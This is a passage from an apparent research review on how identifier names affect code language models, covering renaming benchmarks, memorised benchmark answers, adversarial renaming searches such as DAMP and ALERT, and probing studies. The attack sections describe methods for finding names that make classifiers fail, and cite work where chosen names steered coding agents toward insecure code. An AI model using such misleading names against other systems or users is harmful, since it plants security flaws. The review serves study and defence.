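| LiveCodeBench | GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
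| | Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| | DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| | Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

Le and colleagues report "consistent reductions" on execution tasks in the abstract, but write in the conclusion that such results "remain largely invariant" except where names affect what the code does. The table fits the abstract better, since 31 of the 32 scores for renamed code are lower than the original score. But ten of those drops are under three points, and the samples are small. ClassEval has 37 programs, each worth 2.7 points, so GPT-4o's drop from 76.6% to 70.2% amounts to two or three programs. The large drops on LiveCodeBench are stronger evidence, since Llama 4 Maverick's 23.8-point drop with ambiguous names corresponds to about 23 of the 96 programs.

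The order of the schemes differs from that in Face/Off. On LiveCodeBench, the four models averaged 90.4% with the original names, 87.2% with misleading names, 83.5% with placeholders and 76.3% with ambiguous names. If the models had been relying on what the words meant, misleading names should have lowered the average more than placeholders did.

### Information that the task needs

Some of these drops occurred because renaming removed information the task requires. Code that updates a grid does not show that the game is Minesweeper, just as the arithmetic in `total_price` does not show that the rate is a tax. The difference between the two benchmarks fits this explanation. Renaming lowered scores by up to 29 points on classes with descriptive names and by at most 6 on contest solutions, which often implement a standard algorithm that a model can recognise by its steps. This evidence is not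 conclusive, because replacing names like `a` and `n` with placeholders removes very little information, so even a model that relied on names when the code was sufficient would show a small drop on contest solutions.

An older experiment shows how much code search depends on names. In *How Does Naming Affect LLMs on Code Analysis Tasks?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) renamed different kinds of identifier in Java functions and fine-tuned GraphCodeBERT, a model from 2020, separately on each version. The mean reciprocal rank was 70.4 with the original names. It was 69.8 when random strings replaced the names of called functions, 67.7 when they replaced variable names, 60.9 when they replaced the functions' own names, and 17.4 when they replaced all three.

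The three separate losses add up to less than 13 points, but the combined loss was 53. The different kinds of name evidently repeat much of the same information, so a model can do without any one kind if it has the others. This redundancy also matters for interpreting the type-inference control, which changed only one name at a time.

However, missing information cannot explain why models get worse at predicting a program's output, since the program and its input completely determine the answer. It also cannot explain why misleading names hurt performance more than anonymous ones in Face/Off, because both remove the original names.

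### Unfamiliar input

Programmers seldom write functions full of random strings or placeholders, so a model may do worse on such code because its training data contained little of it. If that is the reason, training the model on renamed code should restore its score. Wang and colleagues trained a model on code renamed in the same way as the test code, but this didn't restore its score for search. It worked better for clone detection, where the model decides whether two pieces of code do the same job. The F1 score for that task was 94.9% with the original names and 86.8% when random strings replaced all three kinds of name. The difference may be because search requires words that connect code to a description, while clone detection can compare one structure with another.

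Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned three of their smaller models on summaries of code with anonymous names. The table shows summarisation scores (ROUGE-L).

| Model | Original names | Anonymous names | Anonymous names, after training on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 19.5 | 13.8 | 15.8 |
| CodeT5 | 22.6 | 16.8 | 19.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 22.2 | 13.6 | 17.9 |

Training recovered between 36% and 49% of the lost performance, so unfamiliarity could account for about that share of the loss in these models. But the models in both experiments had first learned from vast amounts of ordinary code, and a short period of fine-tuning may not make renamed code equally familiar.

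Ambiguous names also seem to hurt performance by making the input itself harder to follow. They carry no false meaning, and each variable is still spelled the same way throughout. But a person tracing the program by hand would find two long strings of lookalike characters harder to tell apart than `var1` and `var2`, and a model may likewise have more trouble matching the occurrences of each variable.

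GPT-3.5-turbo was sensitive to changes unrelated to renaming. When Shen and colleagues inserted a few lines of code that did nothing and left all the names unchanged, its matching accuracy fell from 78.3% to 64.0%, while none of the three other large models lost more than one percentage point. A drop after renaming is therefore weak evidence that GPT-3.5-turbo relies on names, since the added code lowered its accuracy more than placeholder names did.

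### Memorised programs

Public benchmarks often end up in training data, so a model may give the right output for a program because it remembers the answer, and the original names may help it recognise the program. To test for this, Le and colleagues gave models new inputs that should change the output, then counted how often the models still gave the old output from the benchmark. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did so 13 times with the original names, 5 times with ambiguous names and twice with misleading names. Llama 4 Maverick did so 9, 5 and 3 times, respectively.

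This shows that some memorisation took place and that names helped to trigger it, but memorisation does not account for the drops in accuracy. Misleading names suppressed the old answers more than ambiguous ones did, but they lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by only 0.6 points in the main test, compared with 14.2 for ambiguous names. DeepSeek V3 never gave an old answer on LiveCodeBench but still lost 7.5 points with ambiguous names.

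Memorisation seems to matter more for one newer model. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) tests how well models predict the output of short Python functions from the CRUXEval benchmark. One version of the test replaces all identifiers with common names taken at random from popular Python projects. Other versions keep the names and change the syntax, the inputs or the wording of the prompt. The table gives accuracy in per cent for GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, all from the second half of 2025.

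| Model | Original | Renamed | Changed syntax | New inputs | Reworded prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2 | 75.8 | 76.4 | 79.6 | 76.2 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2 | 93.9 | 87.9 | 96.6 | 97.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2 | 98.4 | 95.8 | 99.4 | 99.4 |

Every other change lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy to about the same level, so the first two columns alone are not good evidence that it depends heavily on names. A likely reason is that the model had memorised the answers to about a fifth of the benchmark and could not recall them when anything was changed. The reworded prompt may also have contributed, because it asked the model to consider errors and led it to predict some that did not occur. Spiess and colleagues also ran the models with their default settings, which may have given them different amounts of reasoning before they answered.

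Gemini 3 Pro lost less than one point from renaming, and the difference was not statistically significant. So at least one recent model can predict the output of short functions almost perfectly when the names are unrelated to what the code does. The 11 open-weight models in the study were older and had at most 14 billion parameters, and most of them lost between one and seven points.

Models have more opportunity to rely on memory when they repair a large project. In SWE-bench Verified, a coding agent (a model that can search files and run commands) has to fix 500 real bugs reported in well-known Python projects. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) first gave the models only a task's ID and parts of the bug report. For each model, experts found signs of memorisation in more than 65% of the tasks, such as the names of files that the prompt had not mentioned.

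The researchers then placed a translation layer between the agent and the project. It consistently replaces the words in names throughout the project, including file and module names, but leaves external libraries unchanged. For example, `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`. The renamed project combines the anonymous and misleading conditions because the new words have meanings of their own.

| Model | Tasks solved, original names (%) | Tasks solved, renamed (%) | Change in number of actions |
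|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 37.2 | +63% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 40.4 | +33% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 66.8 | +112% |

GPT-5.1 dates from late 2025, and the other two models from 2026. Chen and colleagues also combined renaming with rewritten bug reports, reordered definitions and reworded code, which reduced GPT-5.4-mini's score to 35.6%. They then applied all these changes to 110 tasks that programmers created after the model's release. GPT-5.4-mini solved 19 of them (17.3%) both with and without the changes.

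This supports the explanation that the model relied on memory over the explanation that renaming makes any project harder to work on. The support is limited because the model solved only 19 tasks here. On the older tasks, the full combination reduced its successes by 24%, and a similar reduction here would have meant only four or five fewer.

What a model remembers also matters. In one task from the Django web framework, an agent needed 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the new ones, but it submitted the same repair both times. The original names let it search for the right function almost immediately. Renaming removes the benefit of familiarity with Django, which is ordinary expertise, as well as the benefit of having memorised an answer. More than 80% of the additional actions that Chen and colleagues analysed went into exploring the project rather than editing or testing.

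### Wrong names next to correct comments

A model can also use a wrong name even when it appears to have understood the code. Guzmán Lorenzo (2026), in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, tested Claude Opus 4.6 on two obfuscated JavaScript programs. One simulates a network whose points push each other apart. Before obfuscating it, Guzmán Lorenzo changed `repulsion` to `attraction` and `damping`, which slows the points down, to `amplification`. The obfuscator then hid the names in an encoded table, and the model had to turn the result back into readable code.

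The model's reconstructed code contained both wrong names in all 12 runs of the main prompt experiment. Three runs used a plain request. The other nine used three stronger prompts, one of which warned that the names might be adversarial and told the model to check each one against the algorithm. Yet in 15 of 17 runs the model also described the operation correctly, for example in a comment about the strength of the repulsion next to a setting called `attraction`.

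Asking the model for a fresh implementation instead of a deobfuscated one had more effect than the warnings. When Guzmán Lorenzo did this, the model kept `attraction` in one run out of five and `amplification` in none. In the second program, which finds the shortest path across a grid, the model kept wrong names in all five ordinary runs and in none of the five fresh implementations. It also corrected wrong names when the code was already readable, although Guzmán Lorenzo ran each of those tests only once.

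These results don't fit the idea that the model simply couldn't tell that the names were wrong. Someone who asks for deobfuscated code may want the original names back, so keeping them is arguably faithful to the request. The model kept even nonsensical names, such as `combustion` for the repulsion, in all five runs. The evidence comes from two programs and one main model, and Guzmán Lorenzo alone judged the comments, knowing which names were wrong.

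This case shows why the summarisation results in *Face/Off* are hard to interpret. A summary that borrows words from misleading names may reflect a misreading of the code, or it may just repeat the available vocabulary. The choice between two descriptions is better evidence, because the model has to pick one account of what the code does. A model's actions are also more informative than its wording. In *NameTrap* (2026), deliberately chosen names steered six coding agents toward insecure code far more often than random or neutral names did.

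### Names and human readers

Programmers use names too, so the models' results should be compared with people's. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, asked 50 computer science undergraduates to predict the output of short Python and JavaScript functions. Each student answered 12 questions without running the code or using other aids. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, gave the same 20 functions to seven models with at most 8 billion parameters, released between 2023 and 2025. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the students and for the two strongest models, both of which write out their reasoning before answering.

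| Reader | Original | Anonymous | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 40.5 | 38.7 | 38.0 |
| Beginners | 34.2 | 26.7 | 26.3 |
| Intermediate | 45.1 | 43.1 | 37.5 |
| Experts | 40.5 | 44.0 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8 | 64.2 | 51.8 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0 | 44.0 | 34.2 |

The two models scored as well with anonymous names as with the originals, but lost 11 to 12 points when the names were misleading. Beginners lost 8 points with both anonymous and misleading names. The experts apparently improved with misleading names, and Le, Nguyen and Nguyen infer that experienced programmers reason from structure. The sample is weak support for that conclusion, because the "experts" were the more experienced undergraduates and their 55.6% works out at 15 correct answers out of 27. None of the models showed a comparable gain, although DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B rose from 9.4% to 13.4%.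 The other four models got less than a quarter of the answers right under any kind of naming, so their scores provide little evidence about the effect of names.

The students' overall average also combines opposite results for the two languages. Their accuracy rose from 37.5% with the original names to 52.5% with anonymous ones in Python, but fell from 43.3% to 21.3% in JavaScript. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the original Python names encouraged students to guess, but each figure is based on only 47 to 67 answers, and different students saw different versions.

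The design may understate the effect of names in everyday code. In every condition except the misleading one, a neutral placeholder such as `myFunct` replaced each function's name, so the "original" code lacked the identifier that had mattered most in Face/Off's summaries. The misleading condition also added a false function name where the others had only a placeholder, which could explain part of the models' drop.

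With the original code, students who answered correctly tended to respond faster than those who answered incorrectly. With misleading names, they were slower, which suggests that they succeeded by tracing the code instead of trusting the names. Using names as a first guess is therefore a normal way to read code, and it saves time when the names are accurate. It becomes a fault when the code contradicts the name and the reader does not revise the guess. By that standard, the 2024 models that chose between two descriptions in Face/Off had a real weakness. Gemini 3 Pro's results show that newer models need not share it, at least for short functions.

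## Adversarial renaming of classifiers and embedding models

In most of the renaming experiments so far, researchers chose the new names before they ran the model. Face/Off, for instance, took its misleading names from randomly selected programs. An adversarial search instead uses the model's responses to find a name that makes it fail. Such searches often succeed, but a high success rate shows only that harmful names exist, not how much harm names usually do.

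### Searching for a name with gradients

*Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (Yefet, Alon and Yahav, 2019) introduced a search method called Discrete Adversarial Manipulation of Programs (DAMP). Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss, a number that is high when the model gives the desired answer a low probability. DAMP instead keeps the weights fixed and calculates how the loss would change if one variable had a different name.

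Since a name cannot change by a tiny amount, DAMP represents it as a one-hot vector *v*. This has an entry for every name in the model's vocabulary, with a 1 for the current name and a 0 for all the others. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, y_bad, and computes

v′ = v − η ∇_v J(θ, c, y_bad),

where J is the loss, θ the weights, c the program and η the size of the step. The gradient ∇_v J gives the rate at which the loss changes as each name's entry increases. In an untargeted attack any wrong answer will do, so the attacker increases the loss for the correct answer, y:

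v′ = v + η ∇_v J(θ, c, y).

The result is no longer one-hot, and DAMP picks the name with the largest entry.

A small invented example shows what this selects. The model looks up a vector e_i for each name, and the gradient's entry for that name is e_i · g, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the looked-up vector. Suppose that g = (0.4, −0.3) in a targeted attack on a variable called `total`, and that the vocabulary has three names:

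| Name | Vector e_i | e_i · g | Entry in v′ when η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `total` | (1, 1) | 0.1 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |
| `message` | (−1, 2) | −1.0 | 0 + 1.0 = 1.0 |
| `index` | (2, 0) | 0.8 | 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 |

DAMP would try `message`, which should reduce the loss for the wrong answer by about 1.1. That estimate is reliable only for small changes, and replacing a whole name is a large change. DAMP therefore renames the variable and runs the model to check whether the answer has changed. If it hasn't, DAMP repeats the calculation from the new name.

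Yefet and colleagues attacked three models, testing each only on programs it had originally got right. One, code2vec, predicts a Java method's name from its body. The others, GGNN and GNN-FiLM, are graph neural networks that fill a gap in C# code by choosing among a few variables. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded by renaming a single variable. The random baseline had as many tries as DAMP.

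| Model | Untargeted, random changes | Untargeted, DAMP | Targeted, DAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec | 65.9 | 94.0 | 17.2 to 89.6, depending on the target |
| GGNN | 3.8 | 42.0 | 31.0 |
| GNN-FiLM | 4.4 | 16.5 | 12.4 |

The paper's headline figure of 89% for targeted attacks on code2vec is the highest among ten target labels, which averaged 39%.

In one example, code2vec correctly labelled a sorting method `sort` with a probability of 98.5%. Renaming the variable `array` to `ttypes` made it predict `contains` with a probability of almost 100%, although the loops and swaps had not changed.

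Part of this weakness came from associations between names and labels in the training data. Yefet and colleagues also tried a gradient-free attack that picks the variable name most closely tied to the target label in that data, and it beat DAMP on four of the ten targets. For GGNN, however, the search worked character by character and could produce nonsense names. Renaming a variable in a different method to `scsqbhj` made the model fill a gap with `SourceType` instead of `DestinationType`. That name has no descriptive content, so a successful attack does not always show that a model relied on the meaning of a name.

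### Restricting the search to natural names

DAMP needs the weights of the attacked model or a similar one. Later methods often need only the attacked model's answers and its confidence in them, and many also try to find names that a programmer might plausibly have used. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) introduced one such method, ALERT. It hides a variable's name, has a pretrained code model suggest replacements, and keeps the 30 whose vectors are most similar to the original's. It then replaces the variables one at a time, starting with those that most affect the attacked model's confidence, and each time picks the name that lowers this confidence most. If that fails, a genetic algorithm combines and mutates sets of replacements.

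Four programmers rated how natural the new names looked on a scale from 1 to 5. ALERT's names averaged about 4, and those from an older method that ignored naturalness averaged about 2. In one C function, both methods fooled the model by renaming `buffer`, ALERT to `queue` and the older method to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`. The table gives ALERT's success rates in per cent.

| Task | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT |
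|---|---|---|
| Detecting vulnerable code | 53.6 | 77.0 |
| Detecting clones | 27.8 | 8.0 |
| Identifying the author | 35.8 | 61.5 |

GraphCodeBERT, whose training included data flow, resisted the attack better than CodeBERT in clone detection but worse in vulnerability detection and authorship attribution. Learning data flow evidently did not make it robust in general. A successful attack also means something different in each task. Naming habits are real evidence of who wrote a program, so a model that identifies authors ought to use them. In vulnerability detection, both models answered only about 64% of yes-or-no questions correctly before the attack. Many of their correct answers were probably close calls that a small change could reverse.

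*Variable Renaming-Based Adversarial Test Generation for Code Model* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) benchmarks seven search algorithms for such attacks. It tests them against CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 on ALERT's three tasks and a fourth, classifying programs by the problem they solve. With natural-looking candidate names, a genetic algorithm succeeded 49.3% of the time on average. Trying random strings without a guided search succeeded 26.2% of the time but used less than a hundredth as many queries to the model, so the difference is partly due to the number of queries.

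The search affected the attack's success more than the plausibility of the names did. The genetic algorithm still succeeded 53.2% of the time when it could choose only from random strings. Plausibility made a much larger difference to people than to the models. Three developers flagged at least 97% of the random strings as unnatural, but no more than 10% of the names chosen for their similarity to the original. Clone detection was the hardest task to attack, with success rates below 21% even when two algorithms were combined.

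Retraining on successful attacks helped, but new searches against the retrained models still succeeded 37% of the time on average. Some of the names also misled GPT-3.5, although Wen and colleagues tested only ten programs for each combination of method and original model. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (2026) combines similar-looking names with changes to the code's structure, and *Vulnerable Code Search* (2026) attacks the models behind code search by searching for replacement names.

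### Worst-case and average reliance

An attack measures the worst case, because it needs to find only one harmful name. Suppose that a fraction *p* of all possible names would make a model fail on a certain program. Someone who tries *k* names at random will find at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If *p*, the chance that a randomly chosen name causes an error, is 1%, the chance of finding such a name is 63% after 100 tries and more than 99% after 500. A guided search needs fewer tries. A model that handles 99% of names correctly could therefore still fail under almost every attack.

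The random baselines show how far the two measures can diverge. For GGNN, DAMP found a harmful name in 42% of programs, while the same number of random changes did so in under 4%. The gap was smaller for code2vec, which random names also often misled. DAMP's search on that model was two names wide and two steps deep, so it tried at most six names. The same number of random names succeeded 65.9% of the time, which means that a single random name must mislead the model at least 16% of the time on average. The error rate on everyday code may differ, because programmers do not pick names at random. Recent coding agents were also more vulnerable to deliberately chosen names. In *NameTrap*, attempts to elicit insecure code succeeded 31.1% of the time with such names, 11.8% with random names and 6.6% with neutral ones.

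On their project's web page, Yefet and colleagues conclude that models such as code2vec often rely heavily on variable names rather than program structure, but one of their own experiments qualifies this. As a possible defence, they replaced every variable name with an "unknown" symbol and ran code2vec without retraining it. Its F1 score was 80.0 on programs it had originally got right, and a version trained without variable names scored 90.4. One new name could mislead code2vec on 94% of these programs, yet it did fairly well on them with no variable names. It must have been using other evidence, such as the syntax and probably the names of the methods that the code calls.

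A successful attack shows only that, for that program, some name has enough influence to outweigh everything else the model has extracted from the code. The structural evidence may be missing from the model's representation, or present but outweighed. A failed attack is also inconclusive, because the search may have missed a name that would have worked.

### Subtracting the effect of names

If names influence a model's predictions more than structure does, reducing their influence should help. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2022) tries this with a method called CREAM, which gives a model three versions of each program: the code without its identifiers, the identifiers alone, and the two together. The model produces a set of scores for each version, Z_f, Z_t and Z_k respectively, and learns to predict the right answer from their average.

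When the trained model is used, CREAM asks a counterfactual question: what would it have predicted from the identifiers alone? It treats that direct effect as the misleading part and subtracts a share of it, α, which leaves

Z′ = Z_f + Z_k + (1 − α) Z_t.

The names still contribute through Z_k, where the model sees them in context. In one of the paper's examples, a sorting function gets the label "open" after its array is renamed `f`, a common abbreviation for a file. With invented scores, the correction would work like this:

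| Label | Z_f | Z_k | Z_t | Sum with α = 0 | Sum with α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sort" | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| "open" | 0.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 2.7 |

The evidence for sorting is the same in both sums, but it only prevails once the names count for less.

The next table shows results for CodeBERT before and after adding CREAM. For the renamed programs, Gao and colleagues replaced each identifier with a random one from the same dataset. The scores are F1 for naming functions and accuracy for the other two tasks.

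| Task | Original names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Naming functions | 40.8 → 40.5 | 17.9 → 26.1 |
| Detecting defects | 63.5 → 64.1 | 57.2 → 62.0 |
| Classifying programs | 98.0 → 98.3 | 95.8 → 97.6 |

CREAM made the model more robust with almost no loss of performance on ordinary code, and most of the gain came from training on the separate versions rather than from the subtraction. Gao and colleagues also tested the trained model with α set to zero, which turns off the subtraction. On PHP function naming, training alone raised the F1 score for renamed code from 23.4 to 31.3, and the subtraction added another 4.5 points. Training also accounted for most of the gain on the other two tasks.

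Performance on renamed code kept improving as α approached 1, but on original code it peaked at around 0.6 and then declined, as one would expect if ordinary names are mostly helpful. Gao and colleagues did not test CREAM against names found by adversarial search. Since Z_k still depends on the identifiers, an attacker could presumably look for names that exploit that dependence.

### Code search with neutral and random names

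An embedding model converts a whole piece of text into one vector. To search code, a program computes a vector for the query and returns the functions whose vectors are closest to it. *CLARC* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how renaming affects this search, using 1,245 pairs of queries and C or C++ functions from public projects. It replaced the original names with either neutral placeholders such as `func_a` and `class_d`, which still show what kind of thing they refer to, or random, meaningless strings. The study did not search for names that would cause errors, so its results are closer to a measure of average reliance on names.

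The benchmark has three groups of functions. Functions in the first group use only standard types and library functions, those in the second use types that the project's programmers defined, and those in the third call other functions from the project. The code for the third group includes the called functions. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank with original, neutral and random names, in that order.

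| Model | Standard types only | Programmer-defined types | Calls to project functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | 58.8 / 40.2 / 29.5 | 46.7 / 15.7 / 11.3 | 17.8 / 5.2 / 5.2 |
| Nomic-emb-code | 86.2 / 84.0 / 72.8 | 91.6 / 67.7 / 48.2 | 64.9 / 34.2 / 26.1 |
| OASIS | 86.5 / 83.7 / 78.7 | 88.3 / 68.9 / 60.2 | 63.5 / 36.1 / 30.5 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-large | 80.2 / 70.1 / 60.8 | 81.7 / 37.1 / 27.6 | 78.8 / 29.4 / 28.6 |
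| Voyage-code-3 | 86.9 / 84.2 / 80.7 | 92.1 / 77.2 / 69.4 | 85.4 / 58.6 / 61.2 |

Neutral names lowered the scores of three of the models by less than three points on functions with standard types, but by 15 to 24 points on those with programmer-defined types. The losses were larger still for functions that call others in the project, except for CodeT5+, whose score was already low.

Renaming leaves `int` and `char` intact but turns a type called `OptAnc` into a name like `class_d`. The researchers infer that how well the models represent such types depends heavily on the types' names. This is partly because renaming removes information that the code doesn't usually provide elsewhere, since a function that uses a type rarely contains its definition. The queries also contribute. A language model wrote them under instructions to leave out variable and function names but state the types of inputs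 and outputs, and one of the published examples mentions `OptAnc` by name. In such cases, renaming removes a word that the query and the code shared, which makes a search engine do worse however well it analyses programs.

Retraining helps to show whether a model does worse on renamed code because neutral names are unfamiliar or because they remove information. After CodeT5+ was trained on code with neutral names, it scored 72.7 with neutral names and 74.5 with the originals on functions with standard types, which reduced the gap from almost 19 points to less than two. For programmer-defined types, a gap of 22 points remained. These results would fit a model that could learn to work from the code when the code was sufficient, but could not recover the information in the type names. OASIS did not follow this pattern, and the same training lowered its score on programmer-defined types with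 both kinds of names.

The researchers also measured how far each function's vector moved when its names changed. The distance correlated with the share of the text that changed (0.34 to 0.76 for neutral names, depending on the model and group) and only weakly with the length or complexity of the code. They take this as evidence that the embeddings depend more on surface wording than on a deep understanding of the program.

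An embedding can move a long way without losing information about structure. Suppose it is the sum of a part *s* that depends on structure and a part *n* that depends on names. Renaming changes *n* to *n′* and moves the vector by the length of *n′* − *n*, while *s* stays the same. Code search gets worse because it compares whole vectors, but if the two parts lie in separate directions, a linear probe trained to ignore *n* could still recover *s* exactly. Similarly, a type probe may fail on adversarial names even though the representation still contains the type information.

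## What probes have found in code models, and what names could have supplied

Much of the evidence that code models represent program structure comes from five lines of probe work published between 2021 and 2024. In nearly all of it, researchers used ordinary code with the original identifier names left in. They did not set out to measure name leaks, where names alone predict a probe's target, but some of their baselines and side experiments suggest how large the leaks could be. Most of the models are small by current standards, with at most a few hundred million parameters.

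### Eight tasks, mostly on Java code

Troshin and Chirkova probed five code models and BERT, a model trained on English text, on eight tasks. Six of the tasks used 10,000 Java methods without comments. Another used 934 Python answers to one programming contest problem, 550 of them correct, and the last used 200 snippets that developers had rated for readability. The table gives the accuracy in per cent for two of the code models, PLBART and CodeT5, using the best layer of the encoder (the part that processes the input).

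| What the probe predicts | Baseline | PLBART | CodeT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 15 common paths leads from the root of the syntax tree to a token | The usual path for that token | 98.9 | 98.7 |
| Depth of the syntax tree | An estimate from the number of tokens | off by 0.87 levels | off by 0.87 levels |
| Whether a variable is in scope | Always "yes" | 95.8 | 98.6 |
| Data flow between two tokens | The usual answer for that pair | 83.3 | 83.9 |
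| The original name of a hidden variable | Word counts | 81.4 | 83.8 |
| Whether an identifier is the wrong one | Word counts | 92.0 | 95.4 |
| Whether a contest answer is correct | Word counts | 76.1 | 77.2 |
| Whether developers find the code readable | Word counts | 77.4 | 75.3 |

All the models beat the baselines, though only narrowly on the last two tasks. BERT did as well as the code models only on those two tasks. Troshin and Chirkova conclude that code models contain basic information about syntax, scope and data flow but limited information about what programs do.

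The baselines differ in how well they would reveal that a probe relies on names. Word counts include the words in names, so a probe that barely beats them has found little beyond the snippet's vocabulary. That is unsurprising for readability, which depends partly on meaningful names. The scope baseline ignores names. *INSPECT* (Karmakar and Robbes, 2023) reports 90% accuracy for this baseline. CodeT5's 98.6% removes most of the remaining errors, but a classifier that used names might also beat 90%. A variable called `i` usually belongs to a loop and one called `e` to an error handler, so either is more likely than `result` to be out of scope when a line inserted further down prints it.

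For the task on wrong identifiers, Troshin and Chirkova replaced an identifier with another from the same snippet. In `total_price`, this could turn `for price in prices` into `for price in tax_rate`. Anyone who knows what the words mean can see that the new line looks wrong, even without following the values. The spelling also gives a clue, because `prices` now occurs only once, as an unused parameter. The probe's 95.4% could therefore reflect an analysis of the program, associations between words, or both.

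### Why the data flow score is hard to interpret

The data flow baseline predicts the most frequent answer for each pair of tokens. If the training data contain many pairs of `i` with `i`, it can learn that these are usually "comes from" links. It can't reliably learn the same for `tax_rate` with `tax_rate` if that pair is rare or absent. A probe could handle both cases by linking tokens with the same spelling, so beating this baseline doesn't show that the probe does more than match names.

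A linear probe has trouble matching names in the first place. It receives the two tokens' hidden states joined end to end, so its preference for "comes from" over "no link" is a sum with a separate contribution from each token:

s(i, j) = u · h_i + v · h_j + c.

In the running example, `prices` on line 1 links to `prices` on line 3, and `tax_rate` on line 1 links to `tax_rate` on line 5. If one swaps the destinations, the total stays the same:

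s(prices₁, prices₃) + s(tax_rate₁, tax_rate₅) = s(prices₁, tax_rate₅) + s(tax_rate₁, prices₃).

The probe should give both real links on the left positive scores and both false links on the right negative scores. It can't do this if the totals are equal, so it must get at least one of the four pairs wrong. It can learn which tokens look like sources and which look like destinations, but not whether a particular source and destination belong together. A probe with this limit could still reach 84% accuracy on a sample of pairs, especially since the unlinked pairs were random combinations of identifiers, constants and similar items.

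A probe with hidden layers can compare the two vectors, so it can check whether two names match. Troshin and Chirkova's three-layer network did significantly better than the linear probe on only one task, data flow. The improvement could come from information about how values move through the program, but it could also come from matching names.

GraphCodeBERT did best on this task, as expected, because its training included predicting "comes from" links. The middle layers were usually the most useful for syntax, scope and data flow, whereas the last layers were best for recovering a variable's name. Recovering a name closely resembles filling in missing tokens, which many of these models were trained to do.

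### Renaming identifiers and masking punctuation

Troshin and Chirkova also used PLBART and BERT to test which parts of the code mattered. They replaced identifiers with placeholders such as `var1` and `var2` in one version of the code, all the language's keywords with `MASK` in another, and all the punctuation with `MASK` in a third.

Renaming identifiers had little effect on performance on most tasks but a large effect on recovering a variable's name. The main text treats naming as the only exception, but the appendix concludes that the models also rely on names for "variable related tasks", which could include scope, data flow and wrong identifiers. Masking keywords also had little effect. Masking punctuation reduced performance the most on every task except naming, and it brought PLBART down to about BERT's level or below. The results appear only as plots, so the size of the smaller effects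 is hard to judge.

For the two syntax tasks, PLBART's probes still located tokens in the tree when the identifiers had become `var1` and `var2`, which is good evidence that they did not rely mainly on the words in the names. It makes sense that punctuation was important, because Java marks blocks with braces and the ends of statements with semicolons, and the researchers had removed the line breaks that would otherwise have helped.

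The experiment shows much less about data flow, because placeholders preserve the spelling match between uses of the same variable. They also preserve the clue that appears when swapping an identifier leaves a parameter unused.

The experiment also doesn't show that punctuation matters more than identifiers as a whole, because masking gave every bracket, comma and semicolon the same replacement, while renaming kept each variable distinct. A fairer comparison would have replaced every identifier with `MASK` too, so that matching spellings no longer identified uses of the same variable.

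If the researchers trained a new probe on each version of the code, as is usual, the result shows only that a probe can work without descriptive names. The probe trained on the original code may still have used them. The experiment also included no misleading names, so it did not test whether a probe would rely on names or on other information when the two conflicted.

### A text-only model as a yardstick

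If a model trained only on English does nearly as well on a probe as a code model, the probe may require little knowledge of code. Karmakar and Robbes (2021) found several such cases in *What do pre-trained code models know about code?*, the first dedicated probe study of code models. They compared BERT with CodeBERT, CodeBERTa and GraphCodeBERT on four tasks, each with 10,000 examples from Java projects. INSPECT extended the work to 15 tasks and eight code models. Both studies used linear probes and left the identifier names in the code.

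The table shows selected results, with accuracy in per cent. The last column gives the range from the weakest code model to the strongest.

| Study | What the probe predicts | Chance | BERT | Code models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Type of syntax tree node | 5 | 89.9 | 85.5–92.6 |
| 2021 | Number of independent paths through the code | 10 | 42.7 | 40.8–46.7 |
| 2021 | Whether the code contains a misspelled type | 50 | 86.9 | 90.1–97.2 |
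| INSPECT | Kind of identifier | 25 | 67.8 | 73.0–79.5 |
| INSPECT | Whether two neighbouring tokens have swapped places | 50 | 51.4 | 50.1–71.2 |
| INSPECT | Whether an identifier is the wrong one | 50 | 54.6 | 50.5–71.0 |
| INSPECT | Number of different variables | 10 | 22.5 | 18.0–33.7 |
| INSPECT | Deepest indentation | 20 | 59.5 | 36.8–64.7 |
| INSPECT | Number of independent paths through the code | 10 | 34.6 | 25.1–39.5 |

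BERT scored 89.9% on node types, where chance is 5%, but a probe can do well on this task by recognising tokens, since a token such as `return` or `+` largely determines its own label. Karmakar and Robbes later replaced the task, partly because it mixed identifiers with keywords. They suspect that BERT came so close to the code models because those models had learned less than expected, rather than because BERT had learned much about code. In INSPECT, three of the eight code models did worse overall than BERT, and only CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT consistently beat it on tasks about the structure of a whole method.

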